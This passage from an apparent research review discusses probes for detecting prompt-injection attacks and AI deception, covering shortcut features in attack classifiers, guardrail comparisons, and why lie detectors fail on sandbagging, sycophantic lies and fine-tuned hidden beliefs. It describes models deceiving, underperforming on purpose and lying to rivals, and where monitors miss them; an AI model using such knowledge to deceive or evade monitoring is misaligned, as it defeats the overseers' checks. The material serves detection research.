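A linear probe on SAE features has one weight per feature, and each feature ideally stands for a single concept, so Fomin could search the weights for shortcuts. Let w_j be the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j(without i) its weight after training without dataset i. The retention score is

r_j = min over i of w_j(without i) / w_j

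A score near 1 means that the weight stays about the same size whichever dataset is left out. A low score means that most of the weight disappears when one particular dataset is left out, and a negative score means that the weight changes sign. The weights in this example are invented.

| Feature | All datasets | Without Mosscap | Without LLMail | Without Enron | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
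| Secret password in the system prompt | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Order to ignore earlier rules | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Email header | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.8 | −2.0 |

The password feature gets nearly all its weight from Mosscap. The email header feature depends on both LLMail, which contains malicious emails, and Enron, which contains harmless ones. A header counts as evidence of an attack when Enron is missing and as evidence against one when LLMail is missing.

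Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. The share was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. On Gemma 3 27B, 44% of the top 50 features fell below 0.5. The exact percentage therefore means little, but some of the features these probes weight most heavily do depend on a single dataset.

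Six of the 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. Comparing only how often features occur under each label would not have revealed this dependence, because by that measure all six look like useful signs of an attack.

Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. A feature for attacker instructions in tool replies would probably lose much of its weight if InjecAgent, the pool's only dataset of such attacks, were left out, even though these instructions are what makes the conversation malicious. A shortcut can also have high retention. If requests in many of the malicious datasets are phrased as commands, a feature for commands keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out.

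Fomin also uses the score to explain individual decisions by multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention. In one example, the probe correctly flagged a role-play jailbreak written in ordinary English, but the third-largest unadjusted contribution came from a feature interpreted as non-English or encoded text. Either the interpretation is wrong or the probe was using a cue unrelated to the request. The second is plausible because one of the malicious datasets consists of multilingual jailbreaks.

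### What happened when Fomin removed the shortcuts

If the 14 features caused the poor results on held-out datasets, removing them should improve those results. When Fomin removed all 14, average AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. Fomin concludes that the experiment does not support the claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. This is more cautious than the abstract for the conference listing, which presented the analysis of these features as a way to understand why classifiers fail to generalise.

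The likely reason is that many other features carry the same information. Suppose 20 features respond to Mosscap's system prompt and each adds 0.5 to the score, for a total of 10. Removing three of them leaves 8.5, still more than enough to flag the prompt. Fomin looked for shortcuts among only 50 of the 131,072 features, and a classifier using the full set could identify a prompt's source almost perfectly, so there were probably many substitutes.

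The choice of test sets may also have hidden an effect of removing the shortcut features. Fomin averaged the AUROC only over datasets that contain both labels, since it can't be computed for the others. But most of the shortcuts came from datasets with a single label, including six from Mosscap. A feature that responds to Mosscap's system prompt is rarely active on other prompts, so removing it could hardly change the results on other datasets. The feature could still raise the cross-validation score, because that test includes Mosscap prompts. Repeating the cross-validation without these features would show whether they inflate the score.

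### Why hiding the source did not help

Fomin also tried to remove information about the source from the raw activations. The weights of a classifier that names the dataset define directions in which the datasets differ. Fomin took the 16 most important ones, u_1 to u_16, at right angles to each other and of length 1, and subtracted each activation vector's component along them:

x′ = x − Σ (u_k·x) u_k

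The malicious-prompt probe then used x′ instead of x. This change affects the probe's scores only if its weight vector has a component along the dataset directions. Those directions accounted for 9.2% of the weight vector's squared length, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Removing the dataset directions lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02. Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

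Fomin interprets this as partial overlap between the directions that identify a dataset and those that indicate an attack. The pool's composition would produce this overlap even if a language model represented dataset identity and malicious intent separately. A classifier that must tell Enron from LLMail can do so partly by telling harmless emails from malicious ones, so the directions it learns include some genuine evidence of attacks. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what can be separated using this pool than of how language models represent malicious prompts.

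Projection was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried, six on Llama 3.1 8B and the last on Gemma 3 27B.

| Remedy | What it does | Change on held-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains features from which a second classifier can't name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weighting | Gives all datasets the same total weight | −1.0 |
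| Inverse-square-root weighting | Makes a milder adjustment for dataset size | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Zeroing SAE shortcuts | Removes the 22 shortcuts found on Gemma | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, and the results of domain-adversarial training varied widely between runs, so a better-tuned version might do more. But earlier work on images gives little reason to expect this. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) found that ordinary training matched or beat eight methods designed for unfamiliar domains when all were tested under the same conditions.

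Reweighting is limited because 11 of the 17 datasets in the pool contain no examples in which the cue and the label disagree. For example, the pool has no harmless message that follows Mosscap's system prompt, and reweighting cannot create one. Domain-adversarial training has a related problem, because hiding the difference between a wholly malicious dataset and a wholly harmless one also hides much of the evidence about the label.

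New examples can supply the missing combinations. Kale and Vishwanath, for example, matched each attack with similar harmless cases. Their probes may still rely partly on features specific to the benchmark, because its simulated applications give the attacker the same bank account or email address throughout, and a probe could learn to detect that string. In new applications, which share none of these strings, the probes distinguished attacks from the same conversations without an attack with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.98 in the applications used for training.

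### Comparison with deployed guardrails

Fomin ran two of Meta's guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, on the same pool. Prompt Guard 2 is a much smaller classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The table shows the percentage of attacks caught by each guard and by the Llama 3.1 8B probe, with the probe's threshold set to match the guard's false positive rate on the harmless datasets. The probe was not trained on the dataset it was tested on.

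| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 (0.4% false positives) | Probe (0.4%) | Llama Guard 3 (3.0% false positives) | Probe (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 45.8 | 97.4 | 63.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 20.4 | 28.9 | 55.6 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 20.5 | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Secret extraction | 100.0 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 54.1 |

At a false positive rate of 3.0%, the probe beats Llama Guard on everything except harmful requests, which Meta trained Llama Guard to detect. At 0.4%, which is closer to what a deployed filter needs, Prompt Guard beats the probe on everything except harmful requests. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a company post about the research, acknowledges that the probe's false positive rate is too high for the probe to be used alone and recommends it as one part of a larger system.

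Prompt Guard may have earned its perfect score on secret extraction by reacting to the system prompt instead of the user's message. Fomin gave it the whole conversation as text, including the system prompt with the password and the order never to reveal it. The pool has no harmless messages with the same system prompt to check this against.

Fomin also asked Llama 3.1 8B itself whether each prompt was malicious, and the results depended heavily on how the question was worded. On a sample of the pool, the model caught 11% of indirect injections with the basic instructions and 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but in that role it also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. With three worked examples, it caught 46.0% at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at about the same rate.

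The InjecAgent test excluded both guards because they can't accept tool definitions or tool messages as input. They can still screen the text a tool returns. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen released detectors this way on two simulated agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless outputs, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% in τ-bench.

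Liu also measured false alarms on harmless tool outputs, which Fomin's pool lacks. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 4.2% of the harmless prompts in Fomin's pool, but 30.1% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message that only confirmed a password change.

PIGuard's results show how much training on the source dataset can help. It caught 95.1% of BIPIA's injections at a false positive rate of 1%, the best result of the fifteen, but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Its published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Liu tested it only on attack strings absent from this data, but those strings came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails, tables and code.

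The training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside τ-bench tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on the attack text gave no advantage when the surrounding format was new, though a small advantage could have gone unnoticed with only nine unseen instructions.

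A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% and 100% of the injections, but it caught only 37.7% on BIPIA. Liu searched the detector's main sources of agent training data and found no text copied from either agent benchmark, though the sources did contain injections planted in documents and tool replies. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training data. The evidence for this as a general rule is suggestive, because only this detector and one other had published enough data to check this way, and the fifteen detectors also differ in size and design.

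## Deception probes that fail on new kinds of lie

The training data for a deception probe must include lies told by a language model. Researchers usually produce these lies by instructing a model to be dishonest or to play a dishonest character. Probes trained on such data often fail on lies that a model tells for other reasons, even if they work on lies about new topics. In *Rift* (2026), for example, a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But all the lies came from the same role-play template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

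### The same statement under two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research described the best-known deception probe in 2025 in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. In both cases they inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, so only the instruction differed.

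The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict the instruction from the activations at each token of the statement. They left out the last five tokens, so the training data would include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. They wanted the probe to detect the intention to deceive instead of the falsehood itself. The score for a new reply is the average of the probe's scores over the reply's tokens.

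This instruction-pair probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on its test settings. In one, the model plays a trading bot that hides insider trading from its manager, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The result was surprising because the training data contained only simple facts. But the training labels record which instruction the model received, not whether it was deceiving anyone, so a probe that detected role-play could fit them equally well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes often flag fiction and harmless role-play as deceptive.

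Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that the choice of threshold was very unstable and that small changes, such as using another layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, later found a discrepancy in their released code. The threshold was supposed to flag 1% of ordinary replies, but the code calculated it from the scores of individual tokens, while the probe judges a reply by its average score. Correcting this reduced the share of role-play lies caught from 96% to 73.2%, which implies that the original threshold was too lenient. The discrepancy doesn't affect the AUROC figures.

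### One probe for ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues tested instruction-pair probes on ten deception datasets, using replies that Gemma 2 9B wrote itself. Five of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know. The researchers also trained probes with instructions aimed at 16 kinds of deception, such as concealment, white lies and giving a convenient answer under pressure. The table compares the AUROC of the default probe with that of the best targeted probe.

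| Dataset | Default probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, chosen on a small sample from three of the datasets, had an average AUROC of 0.721, only 0.032 above the default. Using the best targeted probe for each dataset added 0.108. That larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing how all of them performed on the dataset. When they chose the probe on half of a dataset instead, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Some of the gain from matching probes to datasets is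 therefore real, but an operator would need labelled examples of the expected deception to find the right probe.

The researchers also tested the targeted probes on synthetic examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. This test is easier than the ten datasets because the researchers produced the lies by telling the model to deceive in the way the probe's training instructions describe, though in different words.

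Natarajan and colleagues tested which training choices matter most by training 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of selecting tokens. The choice of instruction explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options tried, which included dozens of instructions but only three layers on Gemma.

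The experiment by Natarajan and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that the probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. Each training pair uses the same statement, so only the instruction distinguishes the two classes. Changing the instruction would therefore affect the probe more than changing the facts, whether the probe had learned to detect intention, role-play or the tone of the instruction.

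With an AUROC of 0.374, the default probe rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies more often than not, a sign that it had learned something other than deception. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or downplay safety information. The model tells the truth, but the default probe flags the reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions to state the opposite of the facts classified the same reply correctly.

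### Missing information or a badly chosen direction

A probe can fail because the activations contain no usable trace of the lie, or because its weights point in the wrong direction. Better training data can correct the weights but can't add information missing from the activations. Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe on part of each test dataset and tested it on the rest. These probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations nearly always contained enough information to separate the labels.

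A deception probe tested on the dataset it was trained on can succeed by using shortcuts, such as a difference between the prompts that led to lies and those that led to honest replies. If a probe trained on one kind of lie still worked on another, that would be better evidence that it detects deception.

A probe can fail even when the right information is present. Suppose that lies in the training data score 3 points higher than honest replies on a component for theatrical style and 1 point higher on a component for deception. The probe weights style at 0.6 and deception at 0.2, so lies score 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2 points higher in total. In a new setting, the lies are terse and score 2 points lower than honest replies on style, but still 1 point higher on deception. The total difference is now 0.6 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −1, so the probe ranks lies below honest replies. Removing the style component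 would restore the correct order.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to remove such components from a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. They split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and kept the first 100. They trained the probe on role-play lies. A search then added one component at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUROC on the new kind of lie. The probe still learned its weights only from the role-play data.

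With 8 to 15 components, this probe performed nearly as well as one trained directly on the new lies. On false reports about insider trading, its AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.706 for a probe that used all the activations. On deliberate underperformance, the two probes scored 0.832 and 0.606. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the original probe didn't help, which suggests the original probe relied most on features specific to role-play.

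However, the search used labelled examples of the new lies. Among 100 components, some would have weights that happened to suit the new data, and the search would find them. Yoo and Skapars tested on held-out examples, which rules out memorisation but not this kind of coincidence. They therefore tried a second method that used no labels from the new setting. A language model read the training examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the contrast between them would apply to other kinds of deception.

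The 19 components it rated highest gave an AUROC of 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the original probe and the search. On deliberate underperformance they gave 0.662, closing only 25%. The insider-trading result is good evidence that the original probe had missed a usable direction, but the underperformance result leaves open whether anyone could find such a direction without examples of the new lie. Both results come from one small model and one training dataset.

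In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on true and false statements of five types, including empirical, logical and fictional ones. The probes transferred well between these types but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which Llama 3.3 70B abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. The honest replies used for comparison followed the same question and user biography, so the probes couldn't have gained much from differences between prompts. A probe trained on all the types together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on every one, so a single direction can work for all of them. However, this probe was tested only on kinds of lie that were included in its training.

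Ying and colleagues found that a covariance-weighted similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle between their weights. This similarity equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In other words, a probe works on a new dataset when it scores replies much as a probe trained on that dataset would. Calculating the similarity requires the second probe, and therefore labels from the new dataset, so operators can't use it to predict failures on data they haven't labeled.

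A probe may learn the wrong direction from the prompts used to train it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated the true answers from the characters' false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, so most of the probe's apparent success had depended on the prompt.

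The low score on the second test may partly reflect unnatural input, because the model would not normally have written the test's true answers in character. But a linear probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on different examples reached 0.976 on the same test. Honesty often coincides with obedience in such datasets, so their training data included questions where the instructions demanded a false answer, to separate the two.

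### Lies that use the same words as honest answers

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, tests detectors on lies that models produced in several situations. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, divided into seven datasets, two of which come from models fine-tuned to lie. On most of the seven, instruction-pair probes performed near chance, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) near 0.5.

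In the hardest dataset, a model that can answer a hazardous question claims not to know the answer. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which uses layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way on layer 40, and its AUROC was 0.936. The choice of layer can therefore matter a great deal on a particular dataset, even though it explained little of the overall variance in Natarajan and colleagues' experiment. The layer-40 probe generally ranked the lies above the honest replies from the same dataset, but it caught none of the 139 lies when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. All the lies scored below that threshold, which had been chosen on different text.

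Even the AUROC of 0.936 is less impressive than it looks, because a simple rule would do nearly as well. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A program that flagged every such denial would catch 90% of the lies and wrongly flag 7% of the honest replies, for an AUROC of 0.916.

Al Zami and colleagues controlled for this by comparing only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.779, but only one in forty random directions scored above 0.733. The probe therefore seems to use some information beyond the words of the reply. That information could be about the topic, because the lies and honest replies answered different questions.

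When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on one of Llama's datasets and tested it on the others, its average AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.732. They then tried a method that needs no labelled lies, using the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. This direction raised the average on Llama to 0.916, but it did worse than the ordinary probes on Qwen2.5 72B. On eight datasets from an outside competition, excluding the models' written reasoning, it averaged 0.705, while an instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784. The instruction-pair probe is unreliable, but a method that beats it on Liars' Bench may not beat it elsewhere.

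### Training on a model's own lies

Instruction-pair probes are trained on off-policy data, meaning statements that researchers wrote and inserted as the model's replies. On-policy data is text the monitored model generated itself. Inserted replies may produce unusual activations, and Kirch and colleagues found that probes perform worse when their training text comes from a source other than the monitored model. Training a probe with on-policy lies might therefore help it transfer to new situations.

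Al Zami and colleagues found some support for this. A probe trained on 3,285 of Llama's own lies and honest answers averaged an AUROC 0.100 higher across five Liars' Bench datasets than one trained on instruction pairs. But the two training sets also differed in their prompts and kinds of lie, so the gain may not come from on-policy data alone.

In August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes tested the idea on a larger scale in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected lies from open-weight models in 12 on-policy settings, where the models denied abilities they had, agreed with mistaken users, contradicted known facts under pressure or gave false explanations of their reasoning. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied, training on half the kinds of lie and testing on the other half.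 These detectors are more flexible than a linear probe because fine-tuning adjusts the language model itself.

AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the model without any fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't help. A detector trained on one kind of denied ability transferred to deliberate failure at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie. On-policy data therefore wasn't enough to prevent detectors from learning features specific to each setting.

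The much larger Qwen3 235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about lies, without fine-tuning. This suggests that a capable model can recognise many lies, but it isn't a direct comparison with the fine-tuned detectors, because each model judged its own replies. Some of the prompts also told the model to lie, which makes the task trivial for a detector that can read them. The labels came from another language model, GPT-5, so a large model may score well partly because it judges transcripts as GPT-5 does.

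### Three explanations for the failure

One of three explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer for the poor transfer is that a model may have no access to the real cause of its answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught the model that a star marked the correct option. When the researchers then put the star on a wrong option, the model chose that option but gave a different reason. If the part of the model that writes the explanation has no information about the star's influence, training can't teach the model to report it. In support of this, models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. But Hopkins and colleagues note that this wording may also help by taking the model out of a role it is playing.

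The other two explanations concern the labels. A reply labelled as a lie may be a reflex, such as agreeing with whatever the user said, or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) suggest both in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, and they also doubt that role-play counts as deception. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt in which a Secret Service agent has reason to hide a security incident from the president. The model replied with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model say otherwise, which suggests that its belief about its identity had changed.

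Random labelling errors can't explain why the detectors in Hopkins and colleagues' study failed to transfer, although the labels were unreliable. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them during cleaning, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models favour their own earlier answers. If a share e of the labels in a balanced test is wrong at random, even a perfect detector will catch a share 1 − e of the labelled lies and flag a share e of the labelled honest replies, so its AUROC will be 1 − e. The fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie, so at most about 5% of those labels can have been randomly wrong.

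Systematic labeling errors are a more plausible cause. If the labels in one setting actually mark agreement with the user, and those in another mark a change of role, a detector can learn either pattern almost perfectly, but there is no reason to expect it to work on the other. Better labels would then change the measured result, but they wouldn't necessarily produce a detector that works on new kinds of lie.

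### Test models that may not have been lying

Cooney and colleagues extend the objection to models fine-tuned to hide something. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the statement or learned the answer as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. If those models weren't lying, a detector that didn't flag them may have been right.

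They also used a language model to check one of the Liars' Bench datasets, in which Llama 3.3 70B gives wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checking model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. Some of the responses labelled as lies may therefore have been correct answers.

To obtain more reliable test cases, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind of model believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only replies where the model's chain of thought showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the belief in 78% of these tasks, compared with 49%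 for a similar model from Liars' Bench.

The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The follow-up probe reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?". The third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. All values are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
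|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three detectors did much worse on the trained lies, although the evidence that these models were lying was stronger than for earlier test models. Bad labels therefore can't explain all the failures of deception probes. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC was still 0.75, so part of its drop comes from its threshold. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 that flags 1% of honest replies catches only 5% of lies.

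Fine-tuning isn't the whole cause either. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, the instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50, while the follow-up probe's reached 0.85. So the instruction-pair probe fails on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning seems to cause the follow-up probe's failure.

A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The method of verifying beliefs favoured it, because the researchers had removed every reply whose reasoning didn't reveal the hidden belief. This filter excludes lies that leave no sign in the written reasoning, which are the cases where a probe would be most useful.

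## Deception detectors that learned a different label

A label confound is a second label that coincides with the intended one throughout the training data. If one model wrote every lie in a dataset and another wrote every honest answer, the labels "lie" and "written by the first model" match on every example, and a detector that learns either one fits the data equally well. When a keyword matches the label 95% of the time, developers can find the exceptions and give them more weight. With a label confound, there are no exceptions in the training data or in a test set from the same sources.

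### Which model wrote the answer

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on an ability test. A model might do this to appear too weak to be dangerous, and a tester who sees only its answers has to distinguish this from real inability. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect sandbagging with probes on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text. They trained the probes on deceptive and honest answers. In a test that mixed answers from different models, the probes caught 89% of the deceptive ones (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When the deceptive and honest answers came from the same model, they caught 2% (0% to 8%). Random flagging with a 5% false positive rate would catch 5% of deceptive answers, which is within that interval.

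This drop could mean that the probes learned a way of lying that differs between models, or that they learned only to recognise the models. An honest-against-honest control distinguishes these explanations by comparing honest answers from one model with honest answers from another. A probe that detects deception should do no better than chance on this comparison, but the probes separated the two groups with high accuracy. Model identity alone was therefore enough to produce a good score, and the same-model test shows that the probes had learned little else. Developers usually test one model at a time, so this cue is missing in actual evaluations.

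Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in trusted monitoring, in which a model the developers trust rates how suspicious another model's answers are. The correlation between correctness and suspicion was −0.66, so the monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers, but so does a model that doesn't know the right ones, and the monitor is supposed to distinguish the two.

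Cross-context consistency is an alternative that needs no labelled lies. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that lacks an ability gives answers that are confused in much the same way however the question is worded, while a model that feigns ignorance has to choose how to appear weak and doesn't always choose the same way. A simple version embeds the answers to several paraphrases of a question and averages the distances between them. In tests by Lin and colleagues, cross-context consistency caught 67% of sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%. Because it uses no training labels, it can't learn model identity from them, though some models may simply be less consistent than others.

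### Two labels that agree on every training example

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a label confound in a game simple enough to analyse exactly. The system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the prompt changes which letter stands for which bit from trial to trial, so detecting a particular letter wouldn't help a probe.

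Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is what the rules of the game require the model to say. On ally trials the two are always equal, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Suppose a researcher fits a logistic regression probe on ally trials only, using the true bit as the label. Logistic regression uses only the activations and the labels, so using the prescribed answer as the label would have given exactly the same weights. No test on further ally trials can show whether the probe tracks the truth or the prescribed answer.

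On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Here are four such trials with invented scores from an ally-fitted probe:

| Rival trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the true bit is the label, A and B are the positives, and the four pairs are A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. Only in B–C does the positive score higher, so the AUROC is 0.25. If the prescribed answer is the label, C and D are the positives. The pairs are the same, but now the positive scores higher in the other three, for an AUROC of 0.75. In general,

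AUROC(true bit) = P(a bit-1 trial scores above a bit-0 trial)

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(a bit-0 trial scores above a bit-1 trial)

Every pair produces either one of these two events or a tie, which counts as half for each, so the two AUROCs always sum to one. An ally-fitted probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for detecting the truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for detecting the prescribed answer.

### When the probe follows the truth

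When the labels fit both the true bit and the prescribed answer, the strength of the features can determine which one the probe follows on rival trials. Suppose the activations contain a feature of size s for the true bit and one of size a for the prescribed answer, each positive for 1 and negative for 0. On ally trials the two features always have the same sign, and a probe trained on these trials with a weight penalty gives them weights in proportion to their sizes. On rival trials they have opposite signs, so the score is proportional to s² − a² when the true bit is 1 and to a² − s² when it is 0. The probe therefore ranks every rival trial correctly if s is 2 and a is 1, and every one wrongly if the sizes are swapped. The AUROC on rival trials can fall from 1 to 0 just because the prescribed-answer feature has become stronger, even though the truth feature is still present.

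An earlier paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". It fitted probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, and tested them on Bob's. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the correct answer, while results from later layers were less predictable. Jayabahu's game shows a similar pattern across layers. In one run with Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the ally-fitted probe's AUROC for the true bit was perfect or nearly perfect in the middle layers, then dropped to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. This would make sense if the answer the model is about to give becomes more prominent towards the output, but neither experiment measured the sizes of the features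 representing that answer and the correct one.

### Adding rival trials to the training data

Mixed-context fitting trains the probe on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. A probe that follows the prescribed answer is now wrong on every rival trial, so the training data no longer fits both the prescribed answer and the true bit. Jayabahu compared the two ways of fitting on the same final-layer activations. The table gives the AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials. Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning that rewarded lying to rivals, and one was instructed to lie to them instead.

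| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-context probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, constant answer | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded, constant answer | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

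The models in the last two rows told every rival the same bit, regardless of the secret bit. Their answers were false about half the time only because the secret bit was 0 about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes didn't invert, so the labels don't necessarily produce the inversion seen in the other rows.

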